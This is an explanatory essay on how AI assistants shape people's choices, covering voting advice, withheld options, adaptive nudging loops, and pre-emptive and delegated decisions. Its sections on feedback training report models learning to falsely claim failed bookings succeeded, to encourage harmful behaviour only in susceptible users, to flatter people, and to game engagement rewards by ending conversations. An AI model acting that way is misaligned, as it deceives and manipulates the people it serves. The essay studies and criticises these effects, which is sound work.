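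It is unclear how many voters this affects. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Chatbots may also decline to answer. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans questioned ChatGPT from their own accounts just before the midterms, and only 2 of its 576 answers to questions about voting gave an outright recommendation. In Hungary, however, the chatbots often said they couldn't tell people how to vote and then ranked the parties anyway.

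### Filtering or withholding

One objection is that an assistant is supposed to leave options out, since few people want to hear about forty phone plans. People who search on their own also consider only a few options, and often not the best ones. If the customer would otherwise have signed up for the plan worth 5 after seeing an advert, even the list chosen against her interests leaves her one point better off.

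German data support this objection. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 voters in the 2025 election on taxes, immigration and climate, and how much each issue mattered to them. They measured each voter's distance from each party by multiplying the distance on each issue by its importance to the voter and adding up the results. Gemini picked a closer party than the one the person had voted for in just over half of cases, and a more distant one in about 12%. The gains were larger among people with little interest in politics or little formal education. Three issues are a narrow basis for judging a vote, but on those issues the advice would have helped far more people than it harmed.

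The same advice was lopsided. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, while the distance formula picked it for 19%. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to 2%, while the formula picked it for 5%. Anyone can check why the formula ranks one party above another and object to its weights, but Atkinson and Saproza could only guess why Gemini departed from it. An assistant can therefore help people choose better than they would unaided and still keep a better option from some of them.

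A better way to tell filtering from withholding than counting the omitted options is to ask whether the customer would accept the reason for an omission if she knew it. She would accept that a plan was left out because it has no coverage where she lives, but not because it pays the assistant's provider no commission. The number of omissions can't settle the question, because an assistant that shows her only the plans worth 10 and 9 leaves out three of the five, yet serves her better than one that shows her the other three and leaves out two.

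Customers rarely know why options are missing, but they can ask for them. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the customer's request, telling the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten open models and from 53% to zero on the two from OpenAI. The table may not explain most of the drop, since telling the models only to pick the cheapest acceptable flight lowered the rate on the open models to 2.4%. It also helped that the models had already been given both flights. An operator that wanted to withhold an option reliably would leave the small carrier out of its database, because the assistant could then truthfully reply that it knows of no cheaper plan.

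How the customer understands the list also matters. Wu and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a cooperative conversation expect each other to give as much information as is needed. Given that expectation, "here are three plans that would suit you" implies that nothing much better is available. The customer who chose the plan worth 6 had no false beliefs about the plans she saw, but she probably believed wrongly that the list left out nothing much better. "Here are three plans from our partner carriers" would not have given her that belief.

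The Dutch chatbots are harder to classify. A voter whose views match the CDA's exactly has no reason to accept its absence from the top of the list. But nothing suggests that anyone meant to hide the party, so this looks like bad filtering rather than withholding. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but the voter misses the party either way. The data protection authority could detect the problem because it knew every party that should have been considered, whereas a customer looking for a phone plan usually has no such list.

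## Nudges that adapt to the individual

An assistant can reframe a choice or trim a shortlist in the same way for every customer. It can also vary its approach from person to person and learn from how each one reacts.

In *'Hypernudge'*, Yeung (2016) explains what is new about a hypernudge by comparing a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps only suggests a route, and when a driver ignores a turn, it works out a new one from the car's position and the latest traffic. Yeung describes feedback in three directions. The system adjusts what a person sees in response to their behaviour, sends data to the company, which can reuse it elsewhere, and makes further adjustments based on patterns across all its users.

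Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. Personalisation alone isn't enough. Mills gives the example of text messages reminding American high school students to apply for financial aid. The wording depended on whether a student had started, half-finished or completed the form, but the messages went out on a fixed schedule and a short script could produce them.

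This adaptation can benefit people. At the insurance company, for example, a default fitted to each employee could have kept some from saving less than they would have chosen to.

### How the loop works

Any choice architect can be seen as a selector, who picks the presentation expected to work best for a given aim. The managers who settled on 3% did this. Software can do it too, without understanding why a presentation works, as long as it has some presentations to choose from, a measurable aim and a record of results. People still decide the aim and what the software may vary.

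Suppose the phone assistant has three ways to pitch the $35 plan. It can quote the price per day, mention travel or point out the fourteen-day cancellation period. It then goes through five steps:

1. It observes the customer, including her data use, the trip on which she ran out of data and her pause when the contract came up.
2. It predicts how likely she is to sign up after each pitch, say 10% for the daily price, 12% for travel and 9% for cancellation.
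3. It shows her one pitch, usually the one with the highest prediction.
4. It records whether she signs up.
5. It updates its prediction for customers like her.

Computer scientists call this a contextual bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best while already spending money on them. Write *x* for what the system knows about the customer, *a* for the pitch, *Q*(*x*, *a*) for the reward it predicts and *r* for the reward it then receives. After each attempt, it makes this update:

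*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← *Q*(*x*, *a*) + α × (*r* − *Q*(*x*, *a*))

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the prediction. If α is 0.01 and a sign-up counts as a reward of 1, a sign-up after the travel pitch would raise that prediction from 12% to 12.88%, while a refusal would instead lower it from 12% to 11.88%.

A system that always used the pitch it predicted would work best might never collect the evidence that another works better. It therefore has to try the others occasionally, which means giving some customers a pitch it predicts will work less well. Those customers are in an experiment, usually without knowing it, and Mills counts this among the burdens that hypernudges can impose.

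### Where the customer's interest comes in

The update rule contains no term for whether the plan suits the customer. Her interests can count only if they are built into the reward, *r*, or into a separate limit on what the system may do.

Suppose the operator earns a $100 commission on the $35 plan and nothing on the $18 plan, which she would otherwise take. If the reward is simply the commission, the system learns to sell the $35 plan as effectively as it can. But the operator could also subtract some of her loss:

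*r* = commission − *w* × the customer's extra cost

Here *w* is the weight the operator gives to each dollar she loses. Since the plan costs her $408 more over two years, a sale earns a reward of 100 − 408*w*, which is positive when *w* is below about 0.25. If the operator valued each dollar she loses at 20 cents, the system would still learn to sell her the wrong plan, but at 30 cents it would learn to steer her away from it.

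The operator sees a click or a purchase at once but may never find out whether the customer regretted the contract a year later. It therefore has to reward the system for something it can measure, and the choice of measure affects what the system learns. In the coffee and hotel experiments by Halimeh and colleagues, plain statements of sustainability information improved people's ratings of the explanations but did not change their choices. A system rewarded for good ratings might settle on plain statements, while one rewarded for sustainable choices would learn to use framing or social norms.

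A simple bandit treats each encounter separately. Reinforcement learning, a broader family of methods, can add up the rewards from a whole series of encounters:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With this objective, a presentation can increase the total reward by changing how the person responds later. The assistant might recommend cheap headphones on which the operator earns nothing, because a customer who likes them will be more likely to trust its advice on a phone plan.

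### An AI system trained to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system of this kind for three simple games. For each game, they trained a neural network to imitate human players, using data from people who had played without being steered. They then trained a second AI, the "adversary", to steer the imitation, because training it directly on people would have taken too long. Finally, they tested the adversary by having it play against new volunteers.

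In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to make players prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

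Simulations suggest that the adversary did this by usually placing the other square's rewards at moments when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so most of them went unseen. Doing this well required a good model of people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm instead of human data reached only about 58% against the imitation players.

In another game, players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This version of the adversary received no information about the individual player, so it caused the extra errors using only what it had learned about people in general.

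The last game shows how an adversary can build a person's trust and then exploit it. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units of money and could pass any share of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that share, and the adversary decided how much to give back. A version trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and gave back nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version the same way, except that they rewarded it for making the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap.

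The experiment was very different from a real purchase. Players had no reason to prefer one square to the other, and the adversary controlled all the feedback they received, whereas a phone customer has her own preferences and can look elsewhere for information. The researchers also compared the 70% with an even split rather than with the best schedule that ignored players' responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much the adversary gained by adapting to each player.

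### Steering that nobody intended

Dezfouli and colleagues gave their adversary an explicit goal, but a system can also learn to steer people when its designers only want them to be satisfied. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for every thumbs-up. Users may give one for a good answer, but also for flattery or a false report that a task is complete. Training makes any behaviour that earns approval more likely, and changing what the user believes is sometimes easier than improving the answer.

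Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with simulated users. In one scenario, the model's booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the original model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

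In a therapy scenario, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change. A company checking average behaviour could easily miss the harmful advice.

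The researchers designed some of the simulated users to approve of bad advice, so the experiment can't measure how common such people are. It does show that a model can learn to identify them through training. The main model was also small and is now old, though similar behaviour emerged in a larger model from another family.

A milder case involving real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in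 a small trial seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of this kind of training at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart, and do so for about one in every thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict these "Love" reactions and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then compared versions of the chatbot on live traffic, with at least a million prompts for each.

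| Weight on "Love" reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Even the 28% increase amounts to only about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages, but the chatbot learned to get them by ending conversations, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant one. Sometimes it repeated its farewell turn after turn. Nobody at Meta wanted this, and it presumably did users little harm, but it is the same kind of failure as the false booking reports. The chatbot also became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be least inclined to question a warm reply.

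Training a system to win over buyers or voters can make it more misleading. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained on the versions the audiences preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm; in the tenth, disinformation fell. With one model, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, and real people preferred the trained model's product descriptions 56% of the time. With the other, disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. The levels mostly stayed low, but the increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

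Meta has since run such a loop over many rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the company's models for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta's researchers collected new conversations, trained models to estimate which replies people would find engaging, and used those estimates to train the next version. Seven of the eight models released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on the measure of how deeply people engaged.

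Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements, because they found users' own signals too noisy to serve as the main reward. They did select training examples using predictions of whether a person would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes. Engagement may have risen partly because the characters got better, as they also became much more reliable at following instructions. The trials can't separate the effect of this improvement from that of any tendency to keep people talking longer than they would like.

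### How powerful are these nudges?

Yeung describes hypernudges as extraordinarily powerful. The main objection to them is that they undermine autonomy. This objection is stronger if they are as powerful as Yeung says, which researchers can test.

Ordinary nudges may be much weaker than they once seemed. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If the outcome follows a normal distribution, an effect of that size places the average nudged person above about two-thirds of people who weren't nudged. In a reply published the same year, Maximilian Maier, František Bartoš and colleagues corrected for publication bias, which arises because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Their corrected average was 0.04, which would place the average nudged person above only about 52% of the others.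 The data were also compatible with no average effect.

An average over such different nudges is a poor guide to any particular one. The effect of the pension default, for example, remains after any correction for publication bias. In 2022 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos made a more useful comparison. They obtained all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies, so no unpublished failures were missing from the average. The nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Selective publication explained about 70% of the gap.

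Most of the nudge units' trials changed a letter, an email or some other message, so they are a reasonable guide to what rewording alone can do. An effect of 1.4 percentage points is small for any one person, but across a million people it changes 14,000 decisions.

Choosing the best presentation for each person could add to this, but only if people differ in what works on them and the system can tell them apart. Suppose half of all customers sign up 14% of the time after hearing the travel pitch and 10% of the time after the cancellation pitch, and these rates are reversed for the other half. Using either pitch on everyone produces a sign-up rate of 12%. Giving every customer the pitch that works better on them raises it to 14%, and a system that guesses the right group three times in four gets 13%. If everyone responds better to the travel pitch, personalisation does no better than using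 that pitch on everyone.

In an experiment by Halimeh and colleagues, framing and social norms led to almost the same share of sustainable choices. This could mean that most people respond similarly to both, or that each works on different people. The researchers assigned the strategies at random rather than trying to match them to individuals, so the results can't show which is true.

Studies that did tailor messages to individuals have had mixed results. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues ran experiments with 1,788 participants and found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones. Much of this evidence came from participants' own ratings of the messages, which may not predict what they would do. The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political messages from GPT-4 on more than 8,000 people and found no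 significant advantage in tailoring them to the reader's characteristics and politics.

Two studies from 2025 tested conversations instead of single messages. In an online debate experiment led by Francesco Salvi, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic information about the person it was debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. Without this information, its advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. This suggests that the information helped, but a clear difference between the two versions of GPT-4 would have been stronger evidence.

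In the other, far larger study, Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than a percentage point on average. Additional training for persuasiveness increased it by up to 51% in relative terms, and changes to the model's instructions by up to 27%.

The last of these results deserves the most weight for political persuasion, because of its size and because it measured changes in opinion directly. It may be less informative about shopping, where people's tastes differ more and they often hold weaker views. In the book experiment described earlier, tailoring the pitch was correlated with more sponsored choices, but may not have caused them. Even a chatbot without any personal data responds to what the person has just said, so these experiments measure what a profile adds to a conversation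 that is already partly personalised, not the full effect of adapting to the individual.

If profiles add so little, most of the loop's effect probably comes from learning what works on people in general. That is how Meta's successive models raised engagement, and how the adversary in the space-bar game caused extra errors without knowing anything about the player. An operator could use the loop to find an effective pitch for the $35 plan and give it to every customer, without needing the phone customer's history.

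Learning about one person also requires observing many of their decisions. Google Maps gets feedback every few seconds, but someone who signs a phone contract every two years gives an assistant very little to learn from. The assistant would have to rely on data from similar customers or on her other conversations. A chatbot with memory may store hundreds of conversations, whereas the experiments on personalisation mostly gave the model a short profile and a single message or conversation. They don't show how much better an assistant would become at steering someone after talking to them every day for a year.

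## Acting on a prediction before the person chooses

So far, the phone assistant has mostly predicted which pitch would work on a customer and then waited for her to decide. A system can also pre-empt her by acting on its prediction before she decides.

An AI system can pre-empt a choice in three ways. It can make a suggestion before people have worked out what they think, as when an email program offers to finish a sentence. It can prepare an action that needs only the person's agreement, as when the assistant filled in the phone application before the customer had asked for anything. It can also withhold an option because it predicts that people would misuse it.

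### Suggestions that arrive before the thought

Autocomplete shows people the words it predicts they will type next, which they can accept or ignore. Most sentences could plausibly continue in many ways, so whoever runs the tool can make it favour continuations that support a particular view. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from an experiment on the death penalty. When a participant typed "In my view," the assistant suggested the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Someone who hadn't yet decided how to end the sentence might easily accept that ending as their own.

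*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early test in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Participants whose AI assistant was biased argued for its side twice as often as those who wrote without AI, and significantly more of them reported sharing its view. But the assistant's arguments might simply have convinced them, as the same arguments in a newspaper might have.

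Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested that explanation in two experiments with 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the 1,485 people in the first experiment each wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, slanted in favour of testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and got no suggestions.

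On a scale from 1 to 5, people with autocomplete ended up, on average, almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. Everyone might have moved slightly, or half the group might have moved a full point and the rest not at all. People who read the list of arguments shifted less, so the arguments alone don't fully explain the effect.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. People usually read a suggestion before rejecting it, and it may still influence what they write instead. This result is less certain than the main one because participants chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may have differed from the others to begin with.

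The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, so the researchers could see how each person changed. Participants wrote about one of four topics, this time with GPT-4. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. People who wrote with the AI moved towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not.

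The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Most participants thought the assistant had not influenced them, and about three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. A warning may fail here because people who know the suggestions are slanted still don't know what they would have written without them.

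To explain the effect, Williams-Ceci suggests that people might adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall afterwards. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations or to show whether the shift lasts. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, points out that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could decide an election, but a half-point shift on a survey taken immediately after writing an essay is weak evidence that anyone would vote differently. Naaman now writes down some thoughts before asking AI for help, so that the first idea comes from the person.

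Early suggestions can also counteract a bias. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which people wrote about job candidates with an AI assistant and then made decisions about them, including what salary to offer. Participants offered "Jennifer" significantly less than "John" when the suggestions were neutral or emphasised stereotypically feminine warmth. The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions described Jennifer as analytical and confident. The participants chose the salary themselves, but the assistant had already influenced how they described the candidate.

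A suggested question can have a similar effect without containing any argument. *AI-Voyager* (2026) studied people using an AI system to examine proposed rules for AI, including a bill on chatbot safety and privacy. One participant clicked on a suggested question about the bill's 60-day limit on keeping data and then noticed that nothing required companies to delete the data afterwards. The discovery was useful, but the system had picked the issue. Another participant said that the AI "wasn't pushing me one way or the other". That could also be true, since people can reach their own verdict on a question the system chose.

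### Actions prepared before the request

Tumin and Edelmann of Columbia University describe how a prediction becomes an action. Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, set out a sequence that fits the phone example closely:

1. The system predicts. The customer will probably accept the first reasonable offer.
2. It prioritises. Of all the things it could do for her, it picks the phone contract, perhaps because that earns a commission.
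3. It prescribes. It settles on the larger carrier's $35 plan.
4. It pre-positions. It fills in the application.
5. It triggers the action it has prepared. Thirty days before the contract ends, it sends her the message with a button to confirm.

She makes her first decision after the fifth step. If the system also pressed the button for her, she would make no decisions. The next section covers that case.

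ChatGPT offered an early version of this in September 2025 with Pulse, a feature that searched a user's past chats overnight, along with their calendar and email if they had linked them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Pulse feature lets ChatGPT start the conversation* says the aim was to provide useful information before the user asked for it. Users received five to ten cards a day, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). OpenAI has since decided to retire Pulse and move the briefings into scheduled tasks. Its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, says proactive features were most useful when they were personalised, led to action and let the user steer them. A scheduled task gives some of the initiative back to the user, who decides whether to have a briefing and what it covers.

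Several companies launched more ambitious assistants in autumn 2026. One was Claude Duet, Anthropic's proactive agent for professionals (Dotson, 2026, *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*). Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, describes it as an attempt to secure a place in users' daily routines. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, notes that Meta's rival, Muse, was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch, but thinks that most people have no idea what to do with these assistants. If so, they will probably rely heavily on whatever the assistant proposes.

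A prepared action works much like a default, because accepting it saves effort. Suppose the phone customer would pay $50 to avoid an evening of comparing plans, but expects the comparison to save her only about $40. She sensibly presses the button. She doesn't know that searching would have led her to the $18 plan and saved her $408. The assistant could prepare any plan that seems reasonable to her and she would accept it, as long as she didn't expect to save more than $50 by looking further. If it had filled in applications for both plans and shown her the two prices, she could have chosen the cheaper one with no extra effort.

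Preparing an action can also make a prediction look more accurate than it was. Suppose 30 customers in 100 would have chosen the $35 plan if they had searched for themselves, but 60 accept it when the application is ready. The system records 60 correct predictions. Thirty of those 60 customers accepted because the assistant had prepared the plan, but the system will learn to predict that people like them want it. To find out how many would have chosen it anyway, the operator would have to prepare nothing for a random group of customers and see what they chose.

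There is little direct evidence of how actions prepared in advance change people's choices. Most recent studies examine how people feel when an AI system acts first. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) tested an assistant that started a conversation after someone had scrolled through about twenty items in a feed, with a remark such as "Your feed is 70% food". People rated this 5.61 out of 7 for acceptability and felt about as much in control as people who started the conversation themselves. But the assistant only offered options, and the feed didn't change until the person clicked. In earlier research for the same project, two participants compared a more proactive version to someone looking over their shoulder.

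Research on writing tools is mixed on the effects of unrequested help. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) found no drop in people's sense that the text was theirs when they received unrequested suggestions, though it had expected one. The researchers suggest that people reject these suggestions more easily because they put no effort into asking for them. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends offering help only on request, because unrequested help can make writers feel managed. However, it tested only requested suggestions, so it doesn't compare the two directly. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) warns that help offered before people ask can feel threatening and discourage them from using it.

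These findings don't show whether the phone customer would end up with a worse plan. Feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control, since most of the people whose opinions shifted in the autocomplete experiments were sure that the assistant had not influenced them. Refusing also takes more effort for the phone customer, who has to start searching for another plan, than for a writer, who can ignore a suggested sentence and keep typing. The pension default is therefore probably a better guide to her behaviour than the writing studies.

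### Options that never appear

A system can also pre-empt people by making an action impossible. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar calls the broader practice "pre-emptive governance". It has three parts: designing unwanted options away, providing wanted ones, and hypernudging people from the unwanted options to the wanted ones.

Lazar's main example of removing an option by design comes from Horizon, Meta's virtual world, where some users had groped other people's avatars. Meta put an invisible boundary around each avatar so that nobody could get close enough to do this. Users therefore can't choose whether to comply, as they could have if Meta had simply banned groping and punished offenders.

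A law differs from pre-emption because people can break it. A driver taking an injured passenger to hospital can exceed the speed limit, explain why afterwards and perhaps be excused. Another driver can contest the fine or campaign to raise the limit. If the car cannot exceed the limit, the first driver arrives late and has nobody to explain the emergency to when it matters.

Lazar argues that law has two "accidental virtues", moral benefits that result from the way it works. A law works only if most people follow it voluntarily, so the government must tell them what it is, which lets them criticise it. They can also disobey it openly and invite others to join them. A system that makes disobedience impossible works just as well if nobody knows the rule. Its designers can still publish the rule and provide a way to appeal, but they have to choose to do so.

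To isolate the problem, Lazar imagines a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, where software blocks every forbidden act. Residents cannot steal, and an advanced language model stops any message that violates the designers' norms. The city needs no police and no duty to obey the law, but residents could still ask who gave the designers the right to decide what is possible. Lazar doubts that anyone could build such a city, because software has flaws and people find ways around it.

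Pre-emptive governance can work without predicting what any one person will do. Horizon's boundary, for example, surrounds every avatar, whatever the people nearby intend. Prediction is needed when the same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it. A question about a toxic chemical might come from a worried parent or a poisoner, and a chatbot has to predict which before it answers. Lazar points out that companies train models to apply broad, sometimes conflicting principles to such cases, which leaves much of the interpretation to the model, and users can't know in advance which requests it will answer.

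Even an accurate filter will block mostly innocent people if few people mean harm. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people who ask about the chemical means harm, and the filter blocks 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. Out of a million people, it blocks 99 who mean harm and 9,999 who don't, so about 99% of the people it blocks are innocent. That might be justified if the danger is grave and innocent people can easily find what they need elsewhere. It is harder to defend when the filter decides who may board a plane or get a loan.

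Legal scholars raised this worry well before today's chatbots. A lawyer who predicts how a court will rule helps the client decide what to do, whereas a no-fly list uses a prediction about someone to take a decision away from them. A court needs evidence that a person has done something, and the accused can see and answer it. A predictive list uses a score instead of proof. A lender might judge an applicant by the apps on their phone or the finances of their online friends, and the applicant may never learn which counted against them. The presumption of innocence formally applies to criminal trials, but it reflects a broader idea that institutions should limit what they assume about people. On this view, people should be able to examine and contest a prediction that takes an important opportunity from them.

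A prediction is hard to contest, even for someone who knows about it. A traveller accused of a past crime can show that they were somewhere else at the time, but a traveller predicted to commit a crime has no similar way to show that they wouldn't have. If they never board the plane, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, Renée Jørgensen (2023) objects that Lazar draws the line between law and software in the wrong place. Law also pre-empts people, often by leaving them out. For example, American women could not have credit in their own name until 1974. They couldn't get a credit card by breaking a rule, because that option exists only if a lender and the law recognise it. Software, meanwhile, struggles to pre-empt general abilities such as speech. During protests in China in 2022, people got around online censors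 by posting long blocks of text that repeated the characters for "good" and "yes".

Jørgensen's distinction seems the better guide to which options a system can remove. An assistant can't stop the phone customer from wanting a cheaper plan or asking a friend about one. But if carriers accepted applications only through a few assistants, an assistant that wouldn't submit hers could keep her from getting the $18 plan as effectively as the old credit rules kept women from getting credit cards. Lazar is still right that software can change such rules faster and apply different ones to each person. Jørgensen agrees that automation leaves fewer officials who might refuse to enforce a bad rule.

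### A fourth face of power?

Political theorists commonly distinguish three "faces" of power. Robert Dahl studied who gets their way when people disagree about a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added that whoever controls the agenda can keep an issue from coming up for a decision. Steven Lukes argued that the deepest form of power shapes what people want. Tumin and Edelmann propose a fourth, "pre-emptive power", which a system has when it can act on its forecasts to rule out some possible futures before anyone consciously decides.

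Much of this looks like control of the agenda. When the phone assistant picks the $35 plan and fills in the application, it determines what the customer decides about and when. The other cases fit the older categories too. A system that signed the contract itself would make the decision, and biased autocomplete changes what people believe and want.

Tumin and Edelmann answer that the older theories assume people set agendas, at roughly human speed. AI changes the speed, scale and visibility of agenda-setting, which makes control of the agenda more effective and harder to challenge but does not obviously make it a new kind of power. A committee chair writes one agenda, and the members can see it and ask why an item is missing. An assistant can set a different agenda for each of a million customers, weeks before they think about their contracts, without a human having to choose any of them.

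A better candidate for a fourth face of power is another of their examples, a trading algorithm that rearranges a portfolio within milliseconds of a forecast. It gains an advantage over slower traders by acting before they can, without making their decisions, setting their agenda or changing what they want. But merchants with faster ships had the same kind of advantage, and it isn't clear that acting first always amounts to power over people who act later.

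The idea is more useful for assigning responsibility. When a system acts continuously on its own forecasts, asking who made a particular decision may not reveal who is responsible. Tumin and Edelmann suggest asking instead who set the system's objective, who chose its data, who set the threshold at which it acts and who designed the way to override it. In the phone example, someone at the operator decided how likely a customer must be to accept before the assistant fills in an application, and whether the commission would affect the choice of plan.

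## Making the decision on the person's behalf

When an AI assistant fills in an application and waits for approval, the customer still decides, even if she only presses a button. Once she tells it to "just sort it out", it can sign a contract without her. How much control she keeps depends on when it tells her what it is doing and whether she can reverse what it has done.

### Degrees of delegation

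| What the AI does | What she can see | What she can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a plan and waits | The recommendation, before anything happens | Nothing has happened yet, so she can ignore it |
| Says it will sign on Friday unless she objects | The chosen plan, if she reads the message in time | Everything until Friday, then only what the contract allows |
| Signs, then tells her | The signed contract | The contract, within its fourteen-day cancellation period |
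| Signs without telling her | A charge on her next bank statement | Perhaps nothing, if the fourteen days are over |

The biggest difference is between the first two rows. If she is too busy to read her messages, a recommendation changes nothing, but an announcement leaves her with a two-year contract. The announcement works as a default, like automatic enrolment in the pension plan.

None of the four arrangements guarantees that she hears about the $18 plan, and she has no reason to use her right to cancel unless she suspects a better plan exists.

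The same agent can have different permissions for different decisions. She might let it reorder toothpaste silently but want it to ask before signing a two-year contract. (Some laws also restrict fully automated decisions, as a later section explains.) *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a paper on when an agent may buy without asking, uses a price ceiling for each category of product. A ceiling limits the cost of a bad decision, but the agent can still choose badly within it. If she had set hers at $40 a month, the $35 plan would have gone through.

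### What a vague instruction leaves open

An agent told to "just sort it out" has to assume how much she values unlimited data and whether she minds a long contract. The larger carrier's plan costs $17 a month more than the small carrier's, so an agent that assumes unlimited data is worth $20 a month to a typical customer will choose the larger carrier. But unlimited data is worth almost nothing to someone who uses 6 GB. She could have explained this if the agent had asked, but she may not have thought to bring it up herself.

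Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who may know more and want something different. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that buy things for people. An estate agent might push for a quick sale to collect the commission sooner. An AI agent with no such motive can still fail the customer by filling the gaps in her instruction with assumptions that don't fit her.

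In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) show how much those assumptions can matter. They built a mock online store that displayed eight products at a time, and told AI agents to use their best judgment about what would suit a typical person. From the same set of fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit model 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choices also shifted substantially when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. A customer could therefore give the same instruction twice and get a different product because of a software update she didn't know about.

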